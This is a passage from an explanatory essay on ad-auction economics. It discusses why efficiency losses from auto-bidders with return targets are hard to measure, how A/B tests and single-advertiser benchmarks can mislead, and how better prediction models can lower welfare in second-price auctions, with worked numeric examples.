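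Li and Tang (2022) write in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* that auto-bidders with return targets have the largest market share in many regions. If so, return targets are common enough to matter, whatever the buyers' ultimate goals.

### Why nobody has measured the loss in a real market

To measure efficiency, researchers need to know what each ad view was worth to the losing bidders as well as the winner. According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, field data usually don't include bidders' values, which also makes it hard to tell whether observed bids are in equilibrium. A platform that supplies the auto-bidders could calculate liquid welfare from its own records, although errors in its sales predictions would carry over into the result.

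*Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) gets around the problem by inferring values from bids in a major online retailer's data, then simulates other auction rules. Its proposed auction produces 79% more total welfare than GSP, a far larger gain than those from boosts. But the study is not about KPI targets, and the new auction also raises the share of ad slots sold by 26 percentage points, so the gain is weak evidence of how often GSP picks the wrong winner.

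*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a large field experiment on ad auctions that ran for 66 days from September 2023 and included about 5 million users of an app platform. The experiment randomly assigned users to see between one and six ads per search and studied the effects on users, advertisers and the platform. All groups had the same GSP auction, so the experiment can't show whether a different auction rule would have allocated the ads better.

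Even an experiment that changed the auction rule could produce misleading results. Li and Tang found that standard A/B tests of second-price auctions are biased, whether they split users or advertisers into groups. An auto-bidder adjusts its bids based on its overall results, so a change for one group of users also affects its bids for the other.

Suppose many users each bring the two ad views from the two-item example. Item 1 is worth $1 to bidder 1 and nothing to bidder 2, and item 2 is worth $0.10 to bidder 1 and $1 to bidder 2. Without a reserve, bidder 1 gets item 1 for free and can afford item 2 every time. If the platform sets a reserve of $0.50 on item 1 for all users, bidder 1 pays $0.50 less per user than item 1 is worth to it. Each item 2 costs $0.90 more than it is worth to bidder 1, so bidder 1 can afford 56% of them. It ties with bidder 2 at $1, and the two split the item 2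 views.

| Users with the reserve | Bidder 1's share of item 2 | Liquid welfare per user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1.10 |
| Half, in an A/B test | 83% in both groups | $1.25 in both groups |
| All | 56% | $1.50 |

In the A/B test, bidder 1 saves an average of $0.75 per user and uses the same multiplier for everyone. If ties are split the same way in both groups, the test shows no difference in liquid welfare. But introducing the reserve for all users would raise liquid welfare by 36%.

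An experiment could avoid this bias by applying each auction rule to a whole market, with separate targets and budgets for each. It would need many markets or long periods, because results can vary for other reasons. Li and Tang computed equilibria for randomly generated second-price markets and often found large differences between an advertiser's best and worst outcomes. Advertisers fairly often won nothing in one equilibrium and a substantial amount in another. The differences seemed to shrink as competition increased, but outcomes in large, realistic markets were still sensitive to changes in the predicted values.

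### Why auto-bidding benchmarks say little about efficiency

Most published tests of new auto-bidding software measure how well it serves one advertiser. Two examples from 2026 involve researchers at Alibaba companies. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-Bid*, train software to win as much value as possible within a budget and a cost target. They score a possible bid by the campaign's expected total value, with a penalty if the cost per sale exceeds the target. With a penalty exponent of 2, for example, a campaign that overshoots its target by 10% keeps 83% of its score. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation*, pursue the same objective but adapt the software to each advertiser's bidding history.

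Bidding software can improve its score on this objective while total efficiency falls. In the two-item example, bidder 1 gets $1 of value if it wins only item 1. If its software finds the multiplier of 11, bidder 1 gets $1.10 and still meets its target. A benchmark would record a 10% improvement, but liquid welfare falls from $2 to $1.10. Software that is better at finding ways to use slack may cause this kind of loss more often.

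Live A/B tests of bidding software can have the same problem. Suppose two groups of advertisers each win $100 of value, and new software lets one group take ad views worth $10 from the other. If the views are worth the same to both groups, the test shows $110 against $90, although total value has not changed. The advantage would disappear if everyone used the new software. Li and Tang make a related criticism of research that optimises bids for one advertiser in a stable environment. They say this research ignores rivals' responses, so the software may not achieve its purpose once all bidders use it.

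More accurate predictions don't guarantee a better allocation either. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (Badanidiyuru, 2026) studies models that learn to distinguish between users they previously treated as identical. It proves that this can't reduce revenue in first-price auctions if bidders have targets, no budget limits and one multiplier each, but shows that it can make the platform's results worse in second-price auctions.

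A small second-price example shows how this can happen to welfare. Four bidders compete for four ad views:

| | View A | View B | View C | View D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's value | $2 | $0 | $0.10 | $0 |
| Bidder 2's value | $0 | $2 | $0 | $0.10 |
| Bidder 3's value | $0 | $0 | $2 | $0 |
| Bidder 4's value | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2 |

Suppose the prediction model can't distinguish view A from view B. Bidders 1 and 2 then both value each of these views at $1. Competition between them eliminates all their savings, and each view has an even chance of going to the right bidder. Views C and D go to bidders 3 and 4, so expected liquid welfare is $6.

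A better model identifies view A as useful only to bidder 1 and view B as useful only to bidder 2. Each bidder now gets that view for free and can spend $2 on another, so bidder 1 can take view C from bidder 3 and bidder 2 can take view D from bidder 4. Liquid welfare is then $4.20, compared with $8 under the best possible allocation.

Badanidiyuru recommends that platforms check model improvements with simulations or A/B tests before relying on them. In second-price auctions, a standard A/B test could miss the effect because bidders 1 and 2 would spend their new savings on users in both groups.
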